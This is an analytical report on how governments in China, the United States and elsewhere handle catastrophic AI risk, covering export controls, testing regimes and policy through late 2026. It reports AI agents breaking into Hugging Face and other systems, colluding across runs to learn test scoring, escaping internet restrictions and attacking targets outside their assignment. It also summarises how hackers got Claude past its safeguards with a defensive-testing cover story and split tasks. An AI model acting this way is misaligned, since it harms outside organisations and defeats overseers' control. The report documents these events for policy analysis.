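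Because China trails the United States in AI, waiting to act may seem safer than it is. Several Chinese experts have told Webster that if AI produces an extraordinary danger, the Americans will probably run into it first. Chinese officials could then block the next open release, or require developers to fix the specific problem and carry on. This approach depends on American companies noticing the danger and making it public in time. It would protect China less as the gap shrinks, and not at all if the danger came from something only Chinese developers had done.

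Webster thinks officials will step in when they see security risks that they can't reduce by other means and that outweigh the economic and diplomatic benefits. One possible trigger he discusses is a cyber disaster caused by a Chinese model, which could damage China's own systems and bring the kind of foreign anger that followed the Covid pandemic. Another is research showing that a model could help someone create a new pathogen. But he adds that regulators could respond without banning open release, for example by requiring developers to remove dangerous material from training data. He also thinks Chinese officials already feel so exposed to foreign hackers that a somewhat better hacking model may not change their calculations much.

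### The first restrictions

By July 2026, Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced AI models. The Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai over about a month to discuss the limits, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The report links the talks to worries about American models such as Mythos and to protecting Chinese technology from theft. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said that China would have to face the fact that some models will become dangerous, according to The News' *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*.

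On October 16 the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The proposal would ban exports of some and require a licence for others. The law firm Akin summarises the categories in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

| Proposed treatment | What it would cover |
|---|---|
| No export | Tools that write and disguise malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems; models trained on China's most sensitive data; powerful AI agents used in highly sensitive settings |
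| Export with a licence | AI that finds software vulnerabilities; the weights, source code and design of leading models; some technology for agents, chips and large computing clusters |
| Possible automatic licence | Publishing restricted technology as open source; running it in a Chinese company's own data centre abroad |
| No control | Technology that is already public; use of a model through an app, a website or a programming interface |

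The ministry's explanation resembles the exposure argument. A spokesperson warned that non-state actors could use such technology to threaten both China's security and "the shared security of humanity", according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The ban on malicious-code tools fits this explanation well, as does a ban in the same proposal, outside the AI section, on exporting methods that make microbes more dangerous.

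The rules for leading models fit a concern about terrorism less well. A model would need a licence if its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, if it had at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranked among the world's top ten on some measure. No Chinese model released by October 20 had reached the first threshold, and ChinaTalk counts only four that had reached the second. A model could meet the third merely because people use it often or because its developer trained it efficiently. A government worried about terrorists would care more about what a model can do in a laboratory or on a network than about its market share. ChinaTalk thinks these controls are mainly meant to protect intellectual property.

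The proposal would also leave developers largely free to publish open-weight models. A developer publishing a restricted model could expect an automatic licence, and IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* quotes the ministry as promising that such exports could go ahead almost as soon as the company reported them. Since technology that is already public would be exempt, companies have a reason to publish their largest models before the rules take effect.

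One part applied immediately, requiring companies to register from October 16 before exporting any technology on the list. Within a week, DeepSeek and the developer MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and foreign licences, according to an account linked to the state broadcaster that ChinaTechNews cites in *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). ChinaTalk suggests that the ministry is using registration to collect information before it decides what to license. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke concludes that Beijing is still letting open models out while making clear that it could stop them.

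The public had until November 15 to comment on the proposed export controls. On December 3, *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, still described them as a proposal.

Even if the ministries adopt every item, these controls would apply to exports and would not limit what a company may train, or what the army, the security services or a Chinese business may use at home. They are good evidence that Beijing wants to decide who else gets its most capable models, but not that it wants to give them up itself.

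### Companies begin to hold back

Some Chinese developers became more careful in the weeks after the proposal. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its newest Qwen model without the weights.

In July, Webster wrote that two signs would suggest the government was limiting open models (*Is China about to constrain open AI models?*). Companies that used to publish their best models would start keeping them closed, and open models would come with government-required limits. Both signs had partly appeared by November, but outsiders can't be sure the government was the cause. Alibaba had already kept one model closed earlier in the year, apparently for business reasons, and later went back to publishing weights. Yao, at Tencent, said that models'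 cyber skills, and soon their biological skills, would reach a point where they could do real harm, and he may have sincerely believed this.

Removing dangerous material from training is also an imperfect safeguard. Moonshot's model came close to Mythos 5 even though Moonshot had removed hazardous cyber data, perhaps because a model that is very good at ordinary programming can work out much of what was removed. Anyone with an open model's weights can also train it further on the material its developer left out.

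DeepSeek went further in late 2026 and published a policy on cyber crime, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. If a model reaches or passes the frontier of capability in one of these areas, DeepSeek may withhold the weights unless its own analysis finds a margin of safety, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), a Bulgarian news report. DeepSeek owes much of its fame to open models, so it would be giving up something valuable. But it only has to document the margin internally, and it admits that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it follows the policy.

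### What a model must pass before release

China checks AI models before the public can use them. In some respects these checks are stricter than any other large country's, but they are mostly about what a model might say.

Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must assess the service's security and register it with the cyberspace regulator. A national standard, in force since November 2025, explains how to do this. Reviewers sample the training data, and at least 96% of the sample must be acceptable. The company then tests the model with forbidden questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them, according to 24.KG's *Китай ужесточил регулирование искусственного интеллекта* (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal. A model that refuses too many permitted questions also fails.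 The tests are based on a list of 31 risks, which begins with content that threatens the state or the socialist system and also includes violence, discrimination and breaches of privacy.

A model could pass all of these tests and still be very good at breaking into power stations. The tests apply to services in China, so a developer that only uploads weights to a foreign website largely avoids them. The first real check on such a release was the export registration of October 2026, which requires the developer to state who will receive the technology and for what purpose, but not to test whether the model can help make a weapon.

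China has organisations that can test for the dangers that the exposure argument is about. In July 2025 the government-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory published an evaluation of 18 Chinese and foreign models for seven dangers, including cyber attacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and AI research without human control. For each danger the laboratory set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for an intolerable risk. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber attacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biology and chemistry. The models it tested are now well out of date.

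They have no power to stop a release, though. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they described as China's version of an AI safety institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) finds that the association's main job is to represent China abroad, and that it does not itself test models as its British and American counterparts do. Some of its members do run tests, but Singer and colleagues say the quality is sometimes unclear. They think the government backs the association mostly to have a voice in international discussions.

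That leaves testing to the companies, which have published very little. Actualno reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers and found published safety results for 3.6% of them, or about 31. Only nine of the 857 had a public risk assessment before launch, according to SecurityLab's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), so most of these results came out after the model had launched. Companies may test more than they publish, and many of the 857 were probably small models that posed little danger.

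Published safety policies, which explain what a company will test for and what it will do if the results are bad, were even rarer. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed general safety commitments, but by the end of 2025 none of the leading developers had published a detailed policy for catastrophic risks. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is mainly a research institute, had published one. DeepSeek's 2026 policy is therefore a considerable change.

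Beijing could easily require more safety testing. It already makes companies run thousands of test questions to protect the Party from embarrassing answers, and it could add tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons or escape human control. The Chinese officials who worry about AI have so far not persuaded the government to do this. In early November 2026 China's main economic planning body said it was speeding up new safety standards for developers, which may begin to address these dangers.

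### Using AI for espionage

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic said with high confidence that the Chinese state backed the hackers. They had told Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a security company, and had split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, while Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, including mapping networks, finding weaknesses, writing code to exploit them and sorting the stolen data. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret.

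A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said he was not familiar with the case and that China opposes hacking. Some independent security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical details others would need to check its account.

If Anthropic is right, the Chinese state, or people working for it, used AI for the kind of attack that Chinese officials now describe as a danger to China. This is consistent from Beijing's point of view, because the hackers chose foreign targets and could stop at any time, so the harm fell on other countries. The proposal to ban exports of malicious-code tools fits the same outlook, since it would keep the tools from foreigners and leave Chinese agencies free to use them.

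The case is weaker evidence about dangers that could reach China. State-backed hackers sometimes work as contractors with considerable freedom, so the campaign may not reflect a decision by senior leaders. The hackers also relied on a model from Anthropic, an American company that could and did cut off their access.

### Who decides

Several organisations with different interests share China's decisions about AI, although the formal models represent the country as one player. Xi and the Politburo set the general direction. The cyberspace regulator oversees political content, the industry and science ministries promote technology, and the commerce ministry controls exports. The planning commission, which promotes growth, also leads some security reviews. In 2026 it helped undo Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company that had moved to Singapore.

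When these bodies disagree, the outcome has often favored growth. In April 2023 the cyberspace regulator published draft rules that would have made companies guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. According to Singer and colleagues, the final version three months later was less restrictive and emphasized development and security equally, at a time when leaders wanted to revive the economy after Covid. Companies also have a say. The commerce ministry says it consulted the main ones before publishing its export list, according to IT之家's transcript of its answers.

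Even experts who warn about catastrophe have to work within these priorities. While China was deciding on the form of its safety institute, groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed for the role. China settled on a loose network that included several of these groups and a centre under the industry ministry, which Singer and colleagues think may be there to represent development interests.

Local officials in China gain from growth and from having a famous company in their city, so they might be tempted to overlook a bad test result from an AI developer their city depended on. During the country's campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, some officials similarly under-reported emissions to protect local factories, until the central government sent its own inspectors.

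Past crises suggest that Beijing can act forcefully once its leaders accept that something is dangerous, but that they may find out late. Officials played down the SARS epidemic for months before the government dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing in April 2003. In Wuhan, police reprimanded doctors for talking about a new illness in January 2020, and a few weeks later the government closed off the city. When regulators decided that the financial company Ant had become a risk, they halted its share sale two days before trading was due to begin. A delay of a few weeks could matter much more with a pathogen or an AI model that was copying itself than with a financial company.

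China has also paused a technology because of an accident elsewhere. Five days after the earthquake that wrecked Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, the State Council stopped approving new nuclear power stations and ordered safety checks on existing ones. Approvals resumed about 19 months later under stricter standards, and for some years only for coastal sites. Webster suggests that Chinese officials may similarly expect the Americans to run into an AI danger first, leaving China time to respond.

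Beijing could have responded in the same way after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Chinese officials and Party writers treated the attack as a serious warning, but the government did not halt releases. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, after carrying out its own security reviews and alerting organisations to weaknesses in their systems. The export proposal came only in October. Officials may have thought the accident too small to justify a pause, or they may have believed that careless American companies were the problem, a view expressed in one commentary on the Qiushi website.

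## What the United States funds, permits and restricts

OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face, is American, and so are the companies that make most of the world's best models. If fear of its own country's models can restrain a government, the American government is a likely example. No public evidence shows that it is building a superintelligence itself. It has encouraged companies to build more powerful models, and since June 2026 it has sometimes limited who may use them. As of early December 2026, it had not limited what companies may train.

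### What Washington has promoted

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a "Manhattan Project-like" programme for AGI its top recommendation. It wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, so private firms would have done much of the work. Congress has not set up such a programme. Trump compared his Genesis Mission of November 2025 to the Manhattan Project, but it aims to apply AI to scientific research, using government laboratories and data.

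The AI Action Plan of July 2025 set out the administration's general policy in more than 90 measures, such as faster permits for data centres and exports of American AI to allies. It called for the government to test leading models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and acknowledged that developers don't fully understand how these models work. But it proposed no limit on what a company could build, and it encouraged open-weight models. Like their Chinese counterparts, American officials may have thought that the open models of the time were harmless enough.

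The government is also a customer of AI companies. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four of them, including Anthropic, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. By May 2026 the department had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems.

Anthropic was not among them, because it had asked the Pentagon not to use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and would endanger American troops and civilians. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued. One court struck down one of the two supply-chain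 designations in August, but another court upheld the other in September, so the Pentagon can still keep Anthropic's products off its systems.

Pentagon officials could reasonably object to a supplier deciding what the armed forces may do, so the dispute doesn't prove that they dismissed the danger. But if they had feared unreliable weapons as much as Anthropic did, they would have given up little by accepting its limit on autonomous weapons.

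### Voluntary tests and an export ban

Until spring 2026, the Trump administration mostly avoided restricting AI companies. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. In December 2025, after Republicans had failed to get Congress to override state AI laws, he told federal agencies to act against them (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*).

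Attitudes toward AI changed in April 2026 because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave it to only about 50 partners. Officials drafted an order asking companies to show the government their most capable models up to 90 days before release. The companies wanted 14 days, according to TAG24's *Trump gives government access to powerful AI models with new executive order*. Trump called off the signing a few hours before the ceremony. He said the United States was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way of that lead, according to CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*.

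Trump signed a weaker version of the executive order on June 2. Companies can choose to let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other partners. The review covers only models whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold set by the National Security Agency. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* notes that an early draft would have made the review compulsory. The signed order rules out any mandatory licence. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the 30 days as a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation.

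Ten days later, on June 12, the government went much further when the Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from every foreign national, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public on June 9. It responded to the order by switching both models off for all its customers, and they stayed off until the department lifted the controls on June 30.

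OpenAI came under similar pressure. On June 26 it confirmed that it would at first give GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. It said it did not want this to become normal procedure, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). In July two people told CNBC that the White House was choosing which companies could use new models, though a White House official denied that it approved releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)).

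The June ban is the strongest American evidence for the exposure argument, because a government that talks constantly about beating China forced a leading American company to withdraw its best product. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes the decision to security fears, although the administration was also feuding with Anthropic at the time. But the ban lasted only 18 days, and Anthropic could keep the models and train better ones. Officials worried about who might use the models, much as China's commerce ministry did when it proposed export controls four months later.

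The left-leaning Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation both concluded that the United States now had a de facto licensing system. Writing about the June 2 order, Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully require licences without a basis in statute. Export law seems to have given officials a way around this limit, at least for models that foreigners use.

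Officials finished the testing framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell how dangerous a model has to be before the government objects.

The Commerce Department's testing centre is weak. It receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget and a twentieth of the most that Anthropic could have earned from its Pentagon contract. The Associated Press' *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* reports that the centre has lost two directors since April and has stopped publishing its findings on how safe certain models are. The National Security Agency has far more money and may do the more important tests, but its threshold concerns only cyberattacks, so a model that could help make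 a pathogen or that tended to resist its operators might not meet it.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI realized only on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

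On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, and in September it disclosed a fourth case. Companies also reported that month that agents had breached outside systems, including government websites, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. These were small losses of control. Some of the victims were American, so the harm reached the country that made the models, as expected under the exposure argument.

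The companies paused some of their work before anyone required them to. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' cyber skills and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks. On September 20 an OpenAI agent in training got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other tool-use training of its most capable models. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

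These pauses cost money, which suggests real concern, but they were short. By December AISI had already tested a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The companies also had commercial reasons for caution, since another break-in could bring lawsuits and drive away customers.

The federal government's first response was slower and milder. There is no sign that it ordered any of the pauses. On September 30 an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, but Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into the attack. Florida went further and tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

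### GPT-6 Astra

"Critical" is the highest level of dangerous ability in OpenAI's safety rules. Under the 2025 version, a model reaches it in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI gave a model this rating for the first time. It began releasing that model, GPT-6 Astra, two days later.

The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full cyber abilities. When AISI tested an earlier version with some of these safeguards off, it attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model.

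The government had forced Fable 5 off the market in June, but it did not stop this release. It may have decided that OpenAI's restrictions were good enough, though outsiders could not check because the government's testing framework was still secret. Officials tolerated a model that its own maker considered extremely dangerous, provided that few people could use the most dangerous part. Restricting access deals with misuse much better than with loss of control, because a model can escape from a laboratory without being released.

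### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories committed themselves to four kinds of control:

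- Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Companies choose their own auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that these auditors have no common testing method. None of the four controls requires a company to stop training a model or withhold it from the public. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), thinks such promises can still shape what people later regard as reasonable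 conduct, even for companies that didn't sign.

The administration has since backed the accord with some pressure. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence. The force told laboratories to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On December 3 the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

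The accord addresses loss of control, which the June order largely ignored. Officials seem to have learned from the break-ins, but they left the companies to decide how to respond.

### What Congress has and has not passed

By early December Congress had passed no law on the safety of the most advanced models. In September Republican senators blocked attempts to pass two AI safety bills quickly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three newer proposals, the SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Under SAFE, the regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require people to supervise AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated research. Of the federal proposals the paper describes, SAFE comes closest to what the exposure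 argument predicts. But most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months, and so far it has one Republican sponsor.

Some US states already have binding laws on frontier AI safety, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. California has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents since January 2026. A New York law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. These laws make dangerous work more visible but do not prohibit it.

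Congress has found it easier to help the industry build. On December 3 Trump signed a law that speeds up permits for energy and infrastructure projects. The White House expects the law to lead to more data centres, and Trump presented it as a way to compete with China. It also requires new data centres to pay for the extra electricity they need or generate their own, according to the Associated Press' *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*.

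### Selling chips to a rival

If American officials believed they were racing China to build a decisive weapon, they would be unlikely to sell China the parts. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The restrictions have always been hard to enforce. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that they depend on officials knowing where chips go after a sale but give officials no way to find out.

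In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful chip though not Nvidia's newest. The US government was to receive 25% of the revenue. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. Of these, 75,000 were for Alibaba, which had announced its roadmap to superintelligence in September 2025.

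None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. The approvals are therefore better evidence of what American officials believed than of what China gained. Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers from Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor. That argument makes sense in a long commercial contest, but not if the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the others.

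In *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, rejects Nvidia's case. He argues that chips determine which country leads and that losing the lead would harm the United States more as models improve. But he accepts that it may be wise to sell chips no better than Huawei's best.

The approvals support Rendall and colleagues' doubts that Washington is racing to superintelligence. This is only partly reassuring, because officials who don't expect superintelligence soon have less reason both to take risks to get it first and to fear that an American company will lose control of it.

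In November policy began to tighten again. The Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, and leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip limits to the yearly defence bill. A scandal over whether a Singapore company had passed restricted chips to China increased support for both measures. Officials and lawmakers were concerned about China's strength rather than the danger of American models.

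### The administration's case for speed

Trump and his advisers argue that the United States leads in AI because it leaves its companies free to innovate. In his June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump credits the lead to the industry's talent and to his refusal to stifle it with "overly burdensome regulation". RANE, a risk consultancy, warned that even the June 2026 limits could slow American companies and help Chinese ones sell competing models abroad.

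This argument is strongest for cyberattacks. A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair them before a criminal exploits them, which was Anthropic's reason for giving Mythos to defenders first. If Chinese companies will publish a similar model within a year, an American ban would leave hospitals with less time to prepare. The formal models also give some support for a government's refusal to stop alone.

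The James Madison Institute makes a reasonable case against letting officials approve models at all. It argues that a White House with this power could extract concessions from laboratories, at first for the public good and later to restrict speech. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes that fear plausible. An administration might also use a safety law to punish a company for being too careful.

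The case for speed is much weaker when the risk is loss of control, because a lead reduces that risk only if someone uses the time to work on safety. Modest checks would also take up little of the lead. In September Trump claimed a lead of at least a year, and a 30-day review would use about a twelfth of a one-year lead, even if all other work stopped during the review.

### Why officials permit what they might not choose

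Hardly any official would choose to have American AI agents break into American companies. But officials only had to decide whether to stop companies from taking that risk, and a number of people had strong reasons to persuade them not to.

The argument about China can sway even a president who has already decided to act. TAG24, citing Politico, reports that before Trump changed his mind in May, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former AI adviser, called to warn him that the order would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. Sacks may well have believed this, but any company that dislikes a rule can make the same claim. Officials can rarely test it, because they would have to know how much the rule would slow American firms and what Chinese firms would do in the meantime.

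Companies also spend heavily on politics. In 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the campaign group Leading the Future with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic, however, has given $20 million to an opposing group. In June 2026 the government's review period fell from 90 days to 30, which gave companies that wanted a shorter review most of what they had asked for.

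Elections can push politicians towards or away from restricting AI. A politician who slows AI down may be blamed for lost jobs and investment at the next election, while voters won't see the catastrophe he prevented. But by November 2026 voters were worried enough to change politicians' incentives. One exit poll found that 56% considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Democrats won both houses and have promised investigations and new rules, though Trump can veto any bills they pass.

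Much of this anger is about electricity bills, water and land, so the permitting law deals with power costs, not with models that escape. Politicians can satisfy many of these voters without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

Disbelief in the warnings may matter more than lobbying. Trump dismissed them as a hoax in September. The officials who acted in June were reacting to a specific model whose abilities they could test. They have not yet had similar proof that a model could kill millions of people or escape for good. After the break-ins, they had evidence that companies sometimes lose control of their agents for a few days, and they asked those companies to hire auditors.

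## Iran, North Korea, Russia and states without leading AI companies

Even if fear of catastrophe restrained the United States and China, it might not restrain a government that is poor, isolated or at war, which might have so little to lose that it would accept dangers a great power would refuse. Iran, North Korea and Russia are the obvious cases. None of them is known to have built a model near the frontier, but none has had enough advanced chips to try, so the lack of such a model is poor evidence that they fear one.

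### What the three states can build

Russia has the strongest AI industry of the three. Its main developers are Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, and Yandex, an internet company. In 2025 they had five supercomputers that ranked between 75th and 201st in the world, according to Vedomosti's *Сбербанк планирует создать третий суперкомпьютер за 500 млрд рублей* (2026). The ranking leaves out many of the clusters that American and Chinese AI companies use, so Russia is probably further behind than those positions suggest. Sources told the newspaper that Sberbank might spend at least 500 billion roubles (roughly $6.5 billion) on another machine. By comparison, OpenAI plans to invest $500 billion in its Stargate data centres.

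Sanctions keep Russia from buying the best Western chips. In May 2026 Sberbank's head, German Gref, said that he wanted to develop the bank's GigaChat model on Chinese chips. But Telepolis.pl's *Rosja uśmiecha się do Chin* points out that Huawei can't make enough for its Chinese customers, and that Russia's own industry hopes to make 65-nanometre chips by 2030. Leading manufacturers were making those about 20 years ago. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal reports that another Russian bank, VTB, has tested a cluster of Chinese chips, but that one of its executives said importing such technology on an industrial scale was difficult.

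The war in Ukraine has further weakened Russia's position in AI. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit data centres that held about 11% of Russia's capacity, and full repairs could take six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Skilled workers have left the country. High military spending also holds back Russian technology, according to Νιάκα's *Η Ρωσία ονειρεύεται την AI του μέλλοντος* (2026).

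President Putin wants AI mainly to raise productivity and make up for a worker shortage. He also wants it to be "sovereign", and a new law puts domestic models under state control, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026). There is no public sign of a Russian project to build superintelligence.

Iran has good universities but very little computing power. According to *La IA iraní bajo las bombas*, an opinion column in Diario Las Américas, Iran's most powerful computer for AI is Simorgh, which runs at 0.56 petaflops, or 5.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> calculations a second. At that speed, it would need more than 1,100 years to do the roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations that went into the most heavily trained Chinese models. AI training uses less precise arithmetic, which runs faster, but even at 20 times the speed Simorgh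 would need more than 50 years. Iran may have other, secret machines. Iranian buyers have paid up to three times the world price for smuggled chips, and American cloud companies don't serve the country.

Iran officially aims to be one of the world's top ten AI powers by 2032. The American and Israeli attacks that began in February 2026 damaged its national AI platform, though officials said the core software had survived, according to Tehran Times' *National AI platform to be redeveloped*. The same newspaper reports that Iran's share of AI conference papers fell from 1.9% in 2014 to 0.5% by 2022.

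Iran's leaders have asked for AI that strengthens their forces. In October 2026 the supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, called for the police to use AI to analyse data, according to The National's *Iran's supreme leader calls for greater use of AI to strengthen security* (2026). The Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, say they already use it in drones and missiles. Iran also sees AI as a weapon its enemies have used against it. In November an Iranian diplomat told the UN Security Council that American forces had used Anthropic's Claude to help choose targets in Iran, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reports.

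Much less is known about North Korea. In May 2026 its state news agency said new cruise missiles used AI for guidance. Yang Uk, a military specialist in Seoul, thought this meant the missiles could recognise targets and steer towards them, according to the Israeli site Kikar HaShabbat. Actualno, citing the Japanese news agency Kyodo, reports that later in the year Kim Jong Un told munitions factories to use AI more widely in offensive and defensive weapons. North Korea trains capable programmers, but there is no reliable public figure for its computing power.

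The evidence is fairly good for Russia, where large companies and a commercial press publish details, and weaker for Iran, where officials have reason to exaggerate. The evidence for North Korea is mostly propaganda and outsiders' guesses. In all three countries, the uses of AI that leaders have described involve tools meant to obey them.

### Getting a model without training one

A state that can't train a dangerous model could still download one. Russian developers already rely on foreign open-weight models. T-Bank, for example, built its T-Pro model on Alibaba's Qwen. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that used a Qwen model to generate commands for searching infected computers and copying documents. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to Russian military hackers.

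Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so even a country with Iran's shortages might be able to run one on a small scale. But a government that relies on downloaded models can use only what others publish. So far, published models have usually been months behind the best ones, and the gap may widen if Chinese companies keep more of their strongest models closed.

A state could also buy access to a closed model. The leading American companies do not offer their models in Iran, North Korea or Russia, but hackers get access through false accounts and resellers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes tools that register accounts automatically and pool them. But by September the group considered the cost of good models and fast computers one of the main barriers for attackers, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors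 are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

Paid access to a company's AI model is useful for hacking or research, but a state could not count on it in a crisis because the company can close the account.

Stealing a model would give a state much more, because it would hold the weights itself. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group said it had not seen state-backed hackers attack frontier models directly, though private companies and researchers had often tried to copy models by studying their answers. Other companies may have seen attacks that Google did not.

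North Korea might be good at stealing AI models. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, and thousands of North Korean programmers have worked remotely for foreign companies under false names. A government with an employee inside an AI company might not need to break in to steal a model, but it would still need expensive hardware to run the largest ones.

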